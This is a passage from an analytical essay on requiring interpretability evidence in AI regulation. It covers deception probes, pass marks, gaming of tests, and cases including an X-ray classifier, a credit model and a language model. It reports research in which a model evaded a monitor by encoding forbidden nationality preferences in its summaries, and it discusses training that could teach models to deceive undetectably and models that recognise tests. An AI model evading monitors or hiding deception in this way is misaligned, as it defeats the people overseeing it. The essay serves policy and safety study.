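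Suppose a probe gives four honest responses scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four deceptive ones 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 16 ways to pair a deceptive response with an honest one, and the deceptive one scores higher in 15 of them. The AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94, so this probe just misses the minimum.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still do no better than chance on one kind of deception. If it scores 90% of deceptive responses above every honest one, and the other 10% are as likely to score below a random honest response as above it, the AUROC is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. That 10% could all be the same kind of deception.

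The minimum also permits many false alarms. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 that flags 1% of honest responses detects only half of the deceptive ones. Among 100,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, it would raise about 1,050 alarms, of which only 50 would be correct.

Seth and Sankarapu base the figure on a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They say its probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. The minimum is slightly below the range that one group of researchers achieved on its own examples, and isn't based on an estimate of acceptable risk. Smith and colleagues, whose co-author Chughtai also worked on the 2025 paper, list it among those that put models in fictional scenarios, where a model may only be playing a role.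 The pilot's probe also has a different task from the earlier ones, because it has to recognise prompts that call for a refusal rather than tell deceptive responses from honest ones.

Seth and Sankarapu give no source for the minimum of 1.5 standard deviations, and more consistent models can meet it more easily. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on average, and the rate varies between sets of prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Disabling the identified parts then has to lower refusals by only 3 points, to 95%, though such a small drop would suggest that those parts do little. A less consistent model, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would need a drop of 15 points.

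Requiring only that training produce some positive change is weaker still, because random variation would produce one about half the time even if safety training had no effect on what the evaluator measures.

### The case against a requirement

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that more than a decade of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks has produced almost nothing useful. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, and any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the unusual cases in which failures often occur. They also describe an analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers needed months to find a group of neurons involved in one task. Those neurons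 explained less of the model's behaviour when the task's format changed slightly.

Some of this criticism has dated since May 2025. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used internal evidence to detect when models are aware of being tested but don't say so, and Lindsey describes a growing need for such methods to investigate why models misbehave. But Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has turned away from trying to explain models completely, and doesn't yet consider its monitoring tools dependable enough to be the main safeguard. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour studying internals by looking for patterns across many neurons. This is close to what the pilot's probe does, so their criticism applies mainly to the pilot's search for responsible parts.

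Seth and Sankarapu reply that the methods' immaturity is why they want a voluntary pilot. This is a good defence of the pilot, but in making it they concede the objection to a compulsory pass mark. A standard set too early could reject the most accurate networks, as a shape-bias rule would have done.

They say the strongest objection is that internal evidence would create false confidence. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of these methods. At the clinic, a clean audit lowers the chance of a serious shortcut from 10% to 4.7%. If the clinic then had its radiologists check fewer X-rays, and this made a flawed classifier more than about twice as harmful, patients would be worse off than without the audit.

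Seth and Sankarapu answer that three lines of evidence are less likely to mislead than one. But in their pilot, the evaluator reruns the developer's code for all three. If the probe responds to chemistry vocabulary instead of danger, rerunning it will give the same score. A second team that built its own probe from its own examples would be a much better check.

A required test also gives developers a reason to train for it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found concern in research on both benchmarks and safety training that optimising a measure can make it a worse guide to what people care about. They want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone uses them to measure safety.

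This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, the probe's true AUROC is 0.93 on each, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.015. Each version has about a 9% chance of scoring 0.95 or more, so the chance that at least one passes is about 85%. Developers could also penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects deception. This might make the model honest, or it might train the model to deceive in a way the probe can't detect, which would make the probe useless for monitoring the model after release.

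Seth and Sankarapu hope that three kinds of evidence will be harder to game than one. Evaluators could also keep their probes and examples secret and count every attempt. Tests on outputs need the same protection, as the retraining of BERT showed, so the risk of gaming is no reason to rely on outputs alone.

The work needed to meet a requirement depends on what evidence counts. Marker swaps take an afternoon, while the work on Chinchilla took months. If every model needed internal evidence, large developers with their own interpretability teams would have an advantage, and a small company that builds on someone else's model might have no access to the weights. Sealed computing can protect a developer's secrets, but Seth and Sankarapu note that most outside evaluators are in the United States and Britain. They also warn that methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for refusals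 could help someone disable those parts.

Finally, a requirement might exclude the most accurate models because nobody can explain them. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the complexity that makes models powerful also makes them opaque, and a hospital that insists on an explainable classifier may miss more cases of pneumonia. But explanations can sometimes improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues cite work on concept bottleneck models, which reach their answers through concepts that experts have specified. One such model for knee osteoarthritis did significantly better after experts edited its predictions. However, the edits took the experts' time, and the result doesn't show that the model would match an opaque one without them. The objection is weak against a rule that requires only evidence about particular features, because an opaque classifier can pass a marker-swap test.

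### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues set three conditions for using claims about a model's internals to evaluate it. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses keep finding the same mechanism, even when the inputs change somewhat. It is predictive if it correctly forecasts what the model will do in cases that nobody has examined yet. They judge that no common family of methods meets all three:

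| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Analysis of attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The conditions are also useful for checking the wording of a criterion. "The classifier shall rely on clinically relevant features" is not falsifiable, because it doesn't specify which features are relevant or how much the others may matter. The clinic could write this instead:

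*On 500 of the clinic's X-rays, replacing the activations that carry the marker's style with those for the opposite style changes the pneumonia score by no more than 0.02 in at least 99% of cases.*

Six larger changes would prove this claim false. To check that it is reproducible, a second analyst could see whether locating the activations again from different X-rays gives the same verdict. To check that it is predictive, the analyst could forecast that the classifier's scores will stay the same with a new style of marker, and then test the classifier on one.

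The prediction is essential. An analyst who picks the wrong activations will find that replacing them changes nothing, so even a classifier that relies heavily on markers will pass. A second analyst using the same method might repeat the mistake. Testing with the new marker would reveal the mistake, because the classifier's scores would change. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that a claim can be falsifiable and reproducible but still not be a sufficient basis for action. The clinic could also require the analyst to show that the method works on a copy of the classifier trained to rely on markers.

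However, trying a new marker is another constructed-input test. For markers, the clinic could drop activations from the criterion and apply the same limit to changes when it swaps the markers themselves. Using activations is worth the extra work only for features that nobody can change cleanly, such as a patient's age, which affects the whole image.

### Three cases

The table applies the four forms of requirement to the clinic's scan classifier, a bank's credit model and a general-purpose language model:

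| Requirement | Scan classifier | Credit model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every model | Excessive for sorting a queue | Easy for simple models, hard for neural networks | Beyond current methods |
| For certain claims | Marker swaps are enough for a claim about markers | Altered applications can reveal forbidden reasons | Internal evidence is useful, but any pass mark would be arbitrary |
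| For changed conditions | Applies when hospitals differ | Applies when the bank lends to new groups | Always applies |
| Disclosure | Cheap and useful | Useful to the bank and to applicants | Feasible now |

A scan classifier doesn't adapt its behaviour to mislead a tester. Anyone who varies the right feature can find out whether the classifier depends on it, so the argument from concealment gives no reason to require internal evidence. Under the rule for changed conditions, which fits best, the seller would list how the clinic's X-rays differ from its own and test whether each difference affects the classifier's answers.

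If the classifier sends patients home, searching its internals for unsuspected shortcuts may be worth requiring too. Suppose the search costs £40,000, follow-up tests clear every false alarm, and p and d are again 10% and 60%. The search is worth its cost if a flawed classifier would do more than about £670,000 of harm.

A credit model's reasons matter even if the model is accurate. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions assessments where the law requires explainable decisions. Smith and colleagues discuss an example of how a forbidden reason can survive a simple check. Researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other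 nationalities more critically.

Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is strategic deception or a reflex. A lending rule doesn't need to distinguish between the two, because the applicant has the same complaint either way. A tester can change only the nationality on an application and compare the decisions.

The bank should ask for more evidence when it begins lending to people it used to refuse. It has repayment records only for its past borrowers, so its test results don't cover the new ones. Evidence about which features drive the new borrowers' scores would help it decide which loans to review by hand.

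People use a general-purpose language model for so many things that its use always differs from its testing. A rule that applied only when conditions change would therefore cover every such model. Internal evidence is more valuable here than in the other two cases because the model may recognise tests, the harm could be very large, and testers cannot add or remove a hidden objective by changing the prompt. But researchers have too few reliable examples of strategic deception to justify a pass mark.

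A regulator could instead require developers to search for hidden objectives and publish what they find, without making approval depend on a score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar argument about the risk of losing control of AI, though not specifically about internal evidence. She considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify, and thinks outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could help develop standards, and everyone could judge the investigators' work.

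Such a report on internal evidence would need to give the same details about methods and planted flaws as an audit in the clinic's assurance case. It would also need to state the model's version and include the searches that found nothing. Publication alone wouldn't prevent a developer from releasing a model after a worrying result, so the regulator would need a separate power to stop the release.
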